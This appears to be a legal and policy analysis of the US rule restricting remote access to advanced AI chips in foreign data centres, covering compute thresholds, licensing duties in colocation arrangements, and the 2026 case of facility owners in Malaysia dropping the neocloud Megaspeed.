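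### What counts towards the threshold?

The main new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to supply certain chips and servers to a data centre if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, large amounts of computing to restricted-country companies. A company falls into this group if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

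The control covers most advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory supplied as a separate component. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, which could make renting easier to license than buying. A Federal Register (2026) notice from January set a presumption of denial for exports of AI hardware to companies headquartered in embargoed countries, even when their sites were elsewhere.

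BIS measures computing power by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per number

The factor of two is there because each such operation combines a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a figure that already counts the two steps separately, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. The control applies when aggregate TPP, the sum for a group of chips, exceeds 12 million. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calculates that 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, would exceed that threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the control's threshold.

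BIS does not appear to have published a megawatt equivalent of the threshold, but the server figures in section three give a reasonable estimate. The 95 servers would draw between 0.74 and 0.97 megawatts, or about 0.9 to 1.2 megawatts with cooling and other building systems. A 10-megawatt data centre full of H100s could therefore hold roughly nine times the threshold.

Newer racks reach the 12 million TPP threshold with less electricity. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* puts a GB300 rack at 3.89 million TPP, so three racks would stay just below the threshold and four, which need about 0.6 or 0.7 megawatts including cooling, would exceed it. But RDP's figure for 4-bit arithmetic gives 4.32 million TPP per rack, which would put three racks over the threshold. A company that rents out exactly three racks would need to know which performance figure BIS accepts.

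The threshold is low compared with the capacity of the invented hall. The hall's 13,000 H100s have about 206 million aggregate TPP, so the neocloud would cross the threshold by giving restricted-country companies access to less than 6% of them. The threshold is also low compared with the computing needed to train a large model. Under the previous section's assumptions, a developer with 758 H100s would need about two and a half years to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations commonly estimated for GPT-4.

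TPP measures speed, and the threshold, as law firms quote it, has no minimum period. On a literal reading, renting 758 H100s for a week counts as much as renting them for a year. This makes the test simpler for a neocloud, which only has to count the chips it makes available, but an annual check could easily miss short rentals.

### Several customers, several buildings

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not clearly resolve whether to combine the computing power of separate customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same neocloud. Each has access to about 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have 12.7 million. A cautious neocloud would count them together.

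The rule does combine "linked data centers", which are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. The link can be digital, so the buildings need not be close together. If the neocloud gave one Chinese customer 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Bangkok, and operated both sites as one pool, the customer would be over the threshold. In colocation, the two halls could belong to different facility owners. Each owner would see no more than half of the arrangement and might not know that the other hall existed.

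A shared building creates the opposite problem. Two neoclouds with no business connection might each rent 400 H100s to Chinese customers from separate floors. Their combined total could exceed the threshold if "data center" means the building, although each neocloud knows only its own customers, but both stay below it if the term means a computing operation. The definitions of "linked data centers" and "aggregate TPP" that law firms quote from the rule do not separate the building from the businesses inside it. The reference to linked sites suggests that BIS is concerned with pools of computing, which favours assessing each neocloud separately. The rule would be much clearer if the final version addressed colocation expressly.

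### What must a chip supplier find out?

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can break the rule without being certain how the chips will be used. In a note to section 744.24, BIS also tells suppliers to obtain information about the foreign data centre's own KYC checks, including whether persons in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers.

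If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS treats this as a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves it before going ahead, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. This gives suppliers a strong reason to turn away customers that keep poor records, even if no restricted-country company is involved.

In colocation, a supplier has to decide whom to ask. Suppose it sells H100s to the financing vehicle for installation in the invented hall. If it sent its questions to the facility owner, the owner would have to answer that it doesn't know who uses the servers. If the rule is read literally, that answer could mean the data centre is "unable to provide" the information, which would put the sale at risk. The supplier needs the answers from the neocloud, and probably from the reseller too. The facility owner could help by confirming the tenant's identity and directing the supplier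 to it.

The questions extend beyond the neocloud's direct customers. The preamble, BIS's explanation at the front of the rule, includes cases where an unrestricted customer trains a model for a restricted-country company, takes part in training one, or provides such a company with models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that suppliers will have to do more checks as a result. A developer in Singapore might be entirely locally owned and still be a concern because it sells access to its model in China. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that data centres may need to amend their contracts with customers, and that those customers may need to amend contracts further down the chain, which would in effect add flow-down clauses.

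Most law firms describe the rule's trigger as the location of a company's headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters, but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a broader group that includes companies located in an embargoed country or controlled from one. Holland & Knight thinks the term "ultimate parent" in the note on KYC checks is broad enough to include control as well as ownership. BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs, and a test based only on headquarters would make such avoidance fairly easy. A supplier would be wise to ask who controls a customer, though control may turn out not to matter.

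All these checks happen before a sale, when the supplier can still refuse to deliver. Once a hall has all the chips it needs, the supplier has much less influence over it.

### Who needs a licence after delivery?

BIS also applies the control after delivery by treating a change of use as a new transaction. The EAR have long covered "in-country" transfers, in which an item gets a new end user or end use within the same foreign country. According to WilmerHale, the rule specifies that a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one is such a transfer. If a neocloud in Johor rented its chips to Malaysian companies for a year and then signed a large Chinese customer, it would need a licence before giving that customer access above the threshold, even though the chips had not moved.

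The quoted text defines the transfer, but law firms describe the company that needs the licence differently. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer places the duty on whoever possesses the equipment, even if they had no part in the original export. WilmerHale includes anyone "in possession of, or responsible for, the hardware", such as a data centre operator that did not import it. The *National Law Review* refers to "the owner, operator, or other party making the transfer". Jones Day says the duty falls on whoever uses or transfers the items for the restricted purpose.

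All four descriptions fit the same company when a cloud provider owns its building and chips, but they can fit different companies in colocation. The table shows how they apply to the invented hall, which is assumed to be outside the United States. The answers are inferences from the parties' roles, since the descriptions do not deal with colocation.

| Company | Does it possess the chips? | Is it responsible for them? | Does it change their use? |
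|---|---|---|---|
| Financing vehicle | Not while the lease runs | Arguably, as owner | Only if it leases or sells them to someone else |
| Facility owner | Arguably, through physical custody | For their surroundings | No |
| Neocloud | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it accepts a restricted customer |
| Reseller | No | Only for its customer accounts | Possibly, if it accepts a restricted customer |
| Developer | No | No | Possibly, if it trains or provides models for a restricted customer |

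The neocloud needs the licence however the licensee is described, because it has the chips under its lease, runs them and decides whom to sell computing to. If the reseller changes the use without telling the neocloud, the neocloud may not know about the transfer, and the reseller, which does know, does not possess the chips. BIS partly addresses this by requiring suppliers to tell recipients to follow its KYC guidance. A neocloud that had received such a notice and never asked about the reseller's customers would find it hard to claim it did not know.

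As under the revoked executive order on computing clusters, the crucial question for a facility owner is whether physical custody counts as possession. A bailment clause would again strengthen the case that it does. WilmerHale's phrase "data center operator" also ordinarily describes a colocation company. If the tenant had disappeared and BIS wanted to hold someone responsible, it could easily find the facility owner.

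The better reading is that the rule does not bind a facility owner merely for having ordinary custody of the chips. A transfer takes place when someone changes the use of the chips, and the facility owner does not control who logs in and normally could not know that the use had changed. The licence application would have to describe customers and computing power, so a facility owner could not complete it without the tenant's help. These reasons would not protect a facility owner that also sold computing from its own servers, because it would be in the neocloud's position for those servers.

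Even if section 744.24 does not require a facility owner to get a licence, an older part of the EAR may restrict the owner once it learns of a violation. General Prohibition Ten bars companies from, among other things, storing, using, financing or servicing an item when they know that someone has violated the EAR in connection with it. Housing and cooling a server could plausibly count as storing or servicing it. An owner that received credible evidence of an unlicensed Chinese user could therefore take a legal risk by continuing to house the server.

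This gives facility owners an incentive not to ask tenants for customer names, because they might learn something that obliges them to act. Deliberate ignorance is a poor defence under the EAR, because BIS can infer knowledge from a company's conscious disregard of the facts. But an owner with no reason for suspicion probably has no duty to investigate its tenant's customers. A written warning from BIS would give it such a reason.

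The hardware owner is most exposed at the beginning and end of the lease. When the financing vehicle buys chips and leases them to the neocloud, it may be making a transfer, and would then have to make the same inquiries as any other supplier. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) accordingly warns companies that finance hardware for foreign data centres, as well as those that own and operate them. During the lease, the vehicle depends on the neocloud's reports. If the neocloud defaults and the vehicle leases the chips to another company in the same country, it has changed the end user and would need to check the new one.

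Suppliers that ship without a licence generally have to pass on a written notice that a later change to restricted use will require BIS's permission. In the example, the recipient might be the financing vehicle, the neocloud or both. The facility owner would receive the notice only if it were a party to the sale or if another company forwarded it, so the owner could house thousands of controlled chips without receiving a notice about any of them.

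### The older rule and its 50% test

BIS also argues that some renting was already illegal. Since November 2023, section 744.23 of the EAR has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau. Many companies understood this to mean chips delivered to such an entity. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS asserts that the words always included chips exported on the entity's behalf. Its examples are a company from a restricted country that buys the chips, directly or indirectly, and one that is a data centre's main remote user, with more than 50% of its computing.

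The two controls cover different arrangements. If a small site with 100 H100s rented 60 to a Chinese company, the rented chips would total less than 1 million aggregate TPP, far below the threshold in the new section 744.24. But they would make up 60% of the site's computing, which is enough for the older section to apply as BIS reads it. If the invented hall rented 1,300 of its 13,000 H100s to the same company, the share would be only 10%, but the chips would total 20.6 million TPP and the rental would require a licence under section 744.24.

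Colocation makes the percentage hard to calculate. Suppose ten neoclouds of equal size share a building and one of them rents all its chips to a Chinese company. The Chinese company uses 100% of that neocloud's computing and 10% of the building's. The second figure would be of little use to anyone exporting chips to the neocloud, so it would make more sense to apply the test to the neocloud's own chips.

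BIS has told companies to report themselves if they violated the older requirement. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* objects that this makes the prohibition retroactive, since the 2023 text did not expressly mention renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier data centre projects contestable. However, the older section restricts exports of chips, so BIS can argue that it never contradicted its 2009 advice about renting out computing. On this reading, an exporter that shipped chips to Malaysia for a mainly Chinese user broke the rule by shipping them. The argument has some force, but companies could reasonably have expected BIS to state this reading during the three years in which such projects were openly under construction.

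BIS could have done this in its guidance of 31 May 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026), the guidance confirmed that companies headquartered in China still needed a licence to receive advanced chips at sites in other countries. That requirement applies to receiving chips, and a Chinese company that rents computing from a Malaysian neocloud does not receive any.

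### The deadline for existing customers

A data centre that was already serving a restricted-country company when the rule came into force must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep providing it with a "significant" amount of computing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by that date isn't enough. A data centre whose application was still under review on 18 February would therefore have to consider suspending the customer.

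The rule doesn't define "significant" in this provision. BIS probably meant the threshold of 12 million TPP, and WilmerHale reads it that way. WilmerHale also points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. The chips arrived before the rule and the customer's use has not changed, so it is not obvious that anyone is making a transfer. A data centre that does not get a licence may "face future export restrictions", which is vaguer than saying that continuing the service would be illegal.

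In the invented hall, the neocloud would be the obvious licence applicant, because it provides the computing and has at least some of the customer information. The facility owner should still ask whether the neocloud needs a licence. If a customer were suspended, the neocloud could lose the income it needs to pay rent, and a restriction on future exports might affect other tenants if it applied to the site. Under its own rules, BIS can impose such a restriction by notifying companies that they need a licence to send specified items to particular persons or destinations. A facility owner whose address appeared in such a notice could lose prospective AI tenants even if it had supplied no computing.

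### An exception for recommendation systems

Section 744.24 does not apply when the data centre provides computing to restricted-country companies only for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products, videos or other content. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that systems incorporating generative models do not qualify. The data centre can't rely on the exception until BIS has received a report on the arrangement.

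The exception requires the system to be designed and used exclusively for recommendations. A social media company could use the same chips to rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, so the neocloud would need ongoing evidence of what the customer runs. Power readings would not be enough, because recommendation systems involve both training and inference.

The exception is also hard to reconcile with BIS's reading of section 744.23. If a Chinese video company used 80% of a data centre's chips, all for recommendations, section 744.24 would not require a licence as long as BIS had received the report. But under the preamble, anyone with more than half of a data centre's computing is the entity "for" which the chips were exported, and the passage that Holland & Knight quotes contains no exception for recommendation systems. A supplier could therefore satisfy section 744.24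 and still need a licence under section 744.23. BIS should state whether the exception applies to both sections, because the companies most likely to use it are large enough to occupy most of a data centre.

### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The requirement applies whatever the chips will be used for, because BIS considers the risk of diversion high. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary may add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight says the rule also requires a licence for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

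In the five countries, no licence is necessary under this part if the ultimate consignee or end user is headquartered in the United States or has an American ultimate parent. The supplier must then send BIS monthly reports that include:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any further end users
- the product's name, stock number and export classification
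- its TPP, the quantity and the transaction date

The facility owner's nationality would not normally matter, because the owner does not take delivery of the chips. An American neocloud could receive chips without a licence in a Malaysian-owned building, but a Malaysian neocloud would need a licence even if its landlord were American. Naming the facility owner as the consignee merely because the chips were going to its address could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a licence was needed, and would give BIS a misleading record.

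An American neocloud would still have to comply with section 744.24, which has no exception for data centres run by US companies. It might receive 13,000 chips in Johor without a licence and then need one before giving a Chinese customer access to 758 of them. BIS would learn about the delivery from the monthly reports, but not about the change of customer.

A facility owner could come directly under the five-country rule if a tenant stopped paying. H5 Data Centers' contract, for example, lets H5 seize a customer's equipment and sell it. If a facility owner in Malaysia had a similar right and sold H100s to a local company, the chips would have a new end user within Malaysia, so the owner would need a licence even though it had never operated them. A lender or financing vehicle that recovered the machines and sold them in Malaysia would need one too. These sellers could avoid the requirement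 by selling to a company with an American parent, but that would reduce the number of buyers and probably the price.

### Data centres inside the United States

*BIS Buys a New Toaster* identifies an apparent gap in the rule. Section 744.24 covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. A chip in a Texas data centre has not left the United States, so the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents it over the internet. The same company could need a licence to use an identical chip in Malaysia.

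Other laws may still apply, such as sanctions against a particular customer, but the proposal to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers has not become a final rule. An American neocloud with halls in Johor and Texas could respond to the remote-access rule by moving its Chinese customers' work to Texas. American courts and investigators could reach the computing more easily there, which may be why BIS was more concerned about foreign sites. But a Chinese developer could still train a model on advanced chips, which the restrictions on selling those chips were meant to prevent.

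The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap. It would let the Commerce Department control foreign persons' remote access to items subject to the EAR, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology reads the bill as covering some access to computers in the United States. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026. A Senate version has sponsors from both parties, but the bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one if the Senate does not act before 3 January 2027.

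### Did BIS need a new law?

WilmerHale questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the remote-access rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to extend that power to remote access. It then went ahead without the act, so opponents can argue that it has claimed a power it recently asked Congress to provide.

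The rule's origins have added to the controversy. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale thinks the announcement suggests that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Being written outside BIS doesn't make the rule invalid, since BIS issued it, but a court might ask whether BIS had properly considered its own earlier opinions.

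BIS has its strongest case when a supplier is about to ship new chips. Export controls have often depended on what the recipient will do with an item, so a plan to rent most of the chips to a Chinese company is relevant to the decision to ship them. Suppliers can also decline an order when BIS expects them to check it.

BIS's case is harder to make once the chips have been delivered. The neocloud keeps the same chips in the same racks and provides the same kind of service to a different customer. BIS has to argue that a new customer gives the chips a new "end use". A challenger would reply that BIS is regulating the service it had placed outside the EAR since 2009. Wiley sees the new rule as narrowing BIS's earlier position without fully reversing it. Small rentals and most other cloud services would remain outside the controls, but that does not explain why renting out chips becomes a transfer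 of them at 12 million TPP.

Applying the rule to a facility owner would stretch BIS's authority further. The owner does not ship the chips or sell their computing power, so BIS would have to treat supplying space and electricity as part of someone else's transfer. BIS would have a stronger legal basis if it first told the owner about a specific violation and then relied on the older ban on servicing the items involved.

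A court challenge might not remove the pressure to comply, because neoclouds need new chips every few years and facility owners need tenants that can obtain them. A supplier worried about its own liability can refuse to sell to a neocloud that will not describe its customers, even if BIS could not penalise the neocloud directly.

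## What did facility owners do when a tenant came under suspicion?

In 2026 two facility owners in Malaysia decided to end their business with the same neocloud, Megaspeed of Singapore. Bridge Data Centres replaced it in February, and DayOne began ending its contracts with Megaspeed in late November. Neither appears to have had a clear legal duty to do so.

### The companies and the suspicions

Megaspeed operated in Malaysia mainly through a subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Malaysia's trade ministry describes Speedmatrix as a data centre tenant that brings in its own servers and AI chips, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Trade records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* show that Megaspeed's Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment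 containing Nvidia chips and technology between June 2024 and February 2026.

US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed sent restricted chips on to China, which would have broken US export controls. Journalists have also reported that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used chips over the network while they stayed in Malaysia. US rules long appeared to allow this kind of remote use.

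Alibaba also had a financial interest in the hardware. In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment to Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, as security for its contractual obligations. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026, according to corporate records described in The Business Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). An unnamed source in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* said Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and called such prepayments common in the industry.

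| Company | Role | Evidence for the role |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres and DayOne | Facility owners | Unnamed people told Bloomberg about both removals; neither company has commented |
| YTL Power | Facility owner in Johor | YTL confirms that it sells colocation; the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran chips there |
| Speedmatrix | Tenant and apparently hardware owner | The trade ministry and corporate records |
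| Megaspeed | Neocloud and parent company of Speedmatrix | Corporate records |
| Apex | Customer that paid in advance and creditor with a claim on equipment | Corporate records for the claim; an unnamed source for the payment |
| Alibaba | Reported end user and parent company of Apex | Unnamed sources for the use; corporate records for the ownership |

### Bridge replaces Megaspeed

Bridge Data Centres, owned by the US investment firm Bain Capital, told lenders on a recent $2.8 billion loan in February 2026 that Zenlayer, a Los Angeles cloud company, had replaced Megaspeed at its Malaysian site. The change covered all 68.4 megawatts earmarked for Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account. At the ratio used for the invented hall, that is enough power for about 49,000 H100s.

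Bridge's letter gave no reason for the switch. Megaspeed was not yet on the Entity List, the US list of parties that need a licence to receive items covered by the EAR, and the remote-access rule was nine months away. The older ban on storing or servicing items involved in a violation might have applied if Bridge knew of the violation, but there is no public evidence that it knew.

Bridge did have a strong financial motive. It began approaching banks for more money around the time of the letter, and by March it was discussing $6 billion for expansion into Thailand and trying to increase a loan for Malaysia to at least $5 billion. Data centre loans depend on steady rent, and a tenant under investigation might lose its supply of chips or its customers. Bridge could make its income look safer by naming an American replacement tenant.

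The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* reports that Bridge removed Megaspeed first, which prompted US banks that had lent to the Malaysian site to tighten the wording of their loan documents. The banks wanted to reduce their own legal risk from possible violations of US law. The known facts do not establish whether the banks demanded the removal. They may have raised concerns privately before February, but the facts fit equally well with Bridge acting early to reassure them. The new wording is not public, so it is unclear whether Bridge must now check its tenants' customers or only avoid tenants that have broken the law.

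It is also unclear how Bridge ended the arrangement. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* describes a terminated contract, but the Bloomberg account says only that Megaspeed was removed and replaced. Bridge could have claimed that Megaspeed breached the contract, negotiated its departure or reassigned capacity it had not fully taken up. EdgeProp's *Exsim cancels Aperia data centre contract* reports that in an earlier Malaysian case, the developer Exsim and its customer Aperia Cloud Services ended a data centre contract by mutual agreement after Singapore began investigating shipments of AI servers. Exsim chose a Japanese company as its main tenant instead. When both sides agree to end a contract, the facility owner does not have to prove that the tenant did anything wrong.

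### What the site visits could establish

Inspectors had entered Megaspeed's sites well before Bridge acted. In late 2024 BIS officials reportedly found Nvidia servers that were supposed to be running still sealed in shipping crates at a site in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware, which relays this from the New York Times, treats the crates as a sign of possible diversion to China. The servers could also have been waiting for installation. Nvidia made several spot checks of Megaspeed's sites in 2025 and saw large numbers of AI servers at Bridge's facilities that autumn.

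Megaspeed cited these visits in its defence. In a December 2025 statement, which it reposted in November 2026, it said inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal chip transfers or other violations. NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties* quotes the company as saying the inspections showed "we are a compliant and legitimate company".

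The Malaysian government rejected that reading, though it did not accuse Megaspeed of an offence. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said nobody had given his ministry evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law. Two days later he told reporters he had no plans to investigate. Reuters reported that he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought GPUs for its own use in data centres. But on 13 November the ministry said that it "has never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and that its visits were part of routine monitoring. By then it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix's chips had left the country. Importing the chips had not required a permit, but re-exporting them had required one since July 2025.

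These statements can all be true, because officials may have visited, seen servers and found nothing unlawful without investigating where every imported chip went. A visit can confirm which machines are in the racks that day. An inspector would also have to compare serial numbers with import records to detect missing machines, and would need the tenant's account data to identify remote users.

CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* reports that Megaspeed responded to the renewed attention by hiring a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance with export controls. A full count could largely settle whether any GPUs were smuggled if the firm matched it to purchase records, but it would not show whether Alibaba had used them.

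### YTL and the report about Alibaba

The New York Times reported in November 2026 that Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. The report cited five people familiar with the arrangement, according to *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, a summary on the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET. In this account, Alibaba would commit to becoming a customer of a company such as Megaspeed, which would use the commitment to raise money for chips and then place them in a data centre. Alibaba and its customers logged in remotely, and the data travelled by cable from Malaysia to China via Singapore.

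YTL Power denied reports that its data centres had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, calling them "completely untrue". Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China* reports the company's explanation that it supplies colocation customers with space, power, cooling and connectivity, under arrangements that comply with Malaysian law and US trade controls. The denial, at least as reported, concerns the transfer of chips and leaves open whether Alibaba used chips that never left Johor. YTL could have provided only colocation without knowing whether Alibaba was using them.

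YTL also said that the remote-access rule did not affect its colocation services, because the rule focuses on companies that import GPUs or sell computing to customers from embargoed countries. That is the more natural reading for a facility owner with ordinary custody of its tenants' machines. It would not protect YTL if YTL had also operated the servers, and the Lowyat.NET summary is inconsistent about who operated them. It says in one place that Speedmatrix ran the hardware, and in another that operators such as YTL would "host and operate" it. The tenant's contract and the list of people with administrator accounts would show which description was right, but neither is public.

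There appears to be no public report that YTL has removed Speedmatrix. Unlike Bridge and DayOne, YTL responded publicly, describing the limits of its role.

### The Entity List and Malaysia's advice

On 23 November the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to the Entity List. Exporting, reexporting or transferring items covered by the EAR to them now requires a licence, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies would become involved in diverting chips. The findings behind the decision on Apex are unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Alibaba called that listing erroneous and said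 Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

The listing did not plainly oblige facility owners to evict Speedmatrix. It restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, whereas a colocation contract mainly supplies space and electricity. A facility owner would need a licence if, for example, it sold Speedmatrix an American network switch, and its technicians would have to be careful about fitting replacement parts. But a tenant that cannot lawfully obtain new chips or spare parts is a poor credit risk, so owners had a commercial reason to end the contract even where they had no legal duty to do so.

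Malaysia's government went further the next day. Its investment authority would notify all data centre operators of the listing and advise them not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. The advice, unlike the US listing, covers what a facility owner sells.

The notice was to be advisory, with no stated penalty for an owner that ignored it. The ministry promised action against anyone who broke the law. Earlier in the month, however, it had said that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls and only expects companies to take them into account, as CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reported. An owner that needs official approval for its next site would still have good reason to comply.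 The advice might also help an owner negotiate a tenant's departure, though whether it would justify termination depends on the contract.

### DayOne ends its contracts

DayOne, another facility owner based in Singapore, began contacting its lenders on 24 November, immediately after the listing. It told them it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, which had rented 18 megawatts in Malaysia, the same amount as the invented hall uses. The termination would be complete within 90 days, a period The Straits Times connects with the remote-access rule's 90-day deadline. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the discussions, and DayOne did not respond to requests for comment.

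The timing suggests that the Entity List was the trigger. Bridge's decision had been public since April, and in May the short-seller Culper Research had drawn attention to Alibaba's financing of Megaspeed. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, so there was reason to treat its claims with caution, but DayOne could have checked the corporate records itself. There is no report that DayOne moved to end the contracts before November. Malaysia announced its advice on the day DayOne began calling lenders, so the advice may have confirmed DayOne's decision rather than caused it.

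DayOne also stood to lose more than the rent on Speedmatrix's 18 megawatts. Its planned share listing in the United States, worth billions of dollars, is now on hold. DayOne may try again in 2027, but the people familiar with the matter said that it would first have to remove every link to Megaspeed and related companies to win investors back. Speedmatrix was also a small tenant compared with the 473 megawatts that Epoch AI estimates for a single DayOne site in Johor. A facility owner that depended on one neocloud for most of its income and had no plans to list shares might have waited for an order before acting.

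The 90-day period also means DayOne did not promise its lenders an immediate shutdown. No report says whether it reduced Speedmatrix's power or closed its network connections in the meantime.

### Where did the chips and the users go?

Megaspeed remained in business in Malaysia after its removal from Bridge, since Speedmatrix still had space at DayOne nine months later. What happened to the machines at Bridge is unknown. Nvidia had seen servers there only a few months before the switch and declined to say whether it had visited since or knew about the switch.

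Zenlayer took over the capacity, but nobody has reported whether it took over the same hardware. It may have brought in its own servers, while Megaspeed moved the old ones to another data centre or put them in storage. Or Zenlayer may have bought or leased the machines already in the racks, which would leave the same chips in the hall under a new tenant. Zenlayer, Bridge and Bain Capital declined to comment, and Megaspeed did not respond.

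Speedmatrix will find it harder to dispose of the machines it has at DayOne. Other facility owners in Malaysia have received the same official advice not to host it. To send the chips abroad, it would need a Malaysian permit and probably a US licence. A sale within Malaysia would now need a US licence too, unless the buyer had an American headquarters or parent company. If Speedmatrix defaulted, Apex could ordinarily enforce its claim, but Apex is also on the Entity List, so handing it the machines would require a licence that BIS would presumably refuse. The machines could therefore sit unused for some time while their owner and creditor looked for a lawful buyer.

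End users could move more easily than the machines, because a company that rents computing remotely can copy its models and data to another provider if it can find one with enough free chips. The New York Times named several other operators that allegedly provide computing to Chinese customers, and Alibaba has its own data centres in Malaysia. No public report traces any customer's work from Bridge or DayOne to a new site, so it isn't known whether the removals stopped any computing or only relocated it.

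### Could the facility owners have found out for themselves?

Bridge and DayOne could exclude Megaspeed without needing to know what the chips were doing. They needed only the tenant's name, which was on their contracts, and a reason to act, which came from outside the building. No published account suggests that the suspicion first came from a facility owner's meters, cameras or technicians.

The owners might have noticed signs of smuggling. Sealed crates take up floor space and use no electricity, so the owner of the site that BIS visited in 2024 could have seen that the tenant was slow to install its machines. The owner's records might also have shown servers leaving, but not whether they were going to China or to another hall in Johor.

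Remote use by Alibaba would have been much harder to detect, because the building's own records do not identify remote users. But two clues were available. The first was Speedmatrix's pledge of equipment to Apex, whose corporate records name Alibaba as its ultimate parent. A careful check of the tenant's finances could have revealed the pledge.

The other clue came from the intelligence firm Infrawatch, which found that computer systems connected to YTL's network at the Johor site carried Alibaba's name, including software for monitoring data centre equipment remotely, according to *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*. A facility owner that sells connectivity could search its own network addresses in a similar way. Either clue would have justified asking Speedmatrix about Alibaba, but neither proves that Alibaba was using the chips or shows how many, and the owner would have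 had to rely on Speedmatrix for the answer.

Even excluding a tenant by name is difficult when its ownership is disputed. Megaspeed's accounts for 2024 included MSFusion, one of the seven listed companies, as a Malaysian subsidiary. By 2026 MSFusion's sole shareholder was a Cayman Islands company, and *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist* reports that MSFusion denies any equity relationship with Megaspeed. Facility owners don't have to resolve that dispute because the US has listed MSFusion, but the listing would not help them with a new, unlisted company.

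MSFusion had also agreed to buy about 21 hectares in Johor for a proposed data centre. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* reports that someone paid the outstanding balance after the seller issued a default notice in August 2026, but that the seller's announcement did not say where the money came from. If MSFusion built and ran the site itself, no separate facility owner could turn it away.

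## Can a facility owner be made to shut down a tenant's computing?

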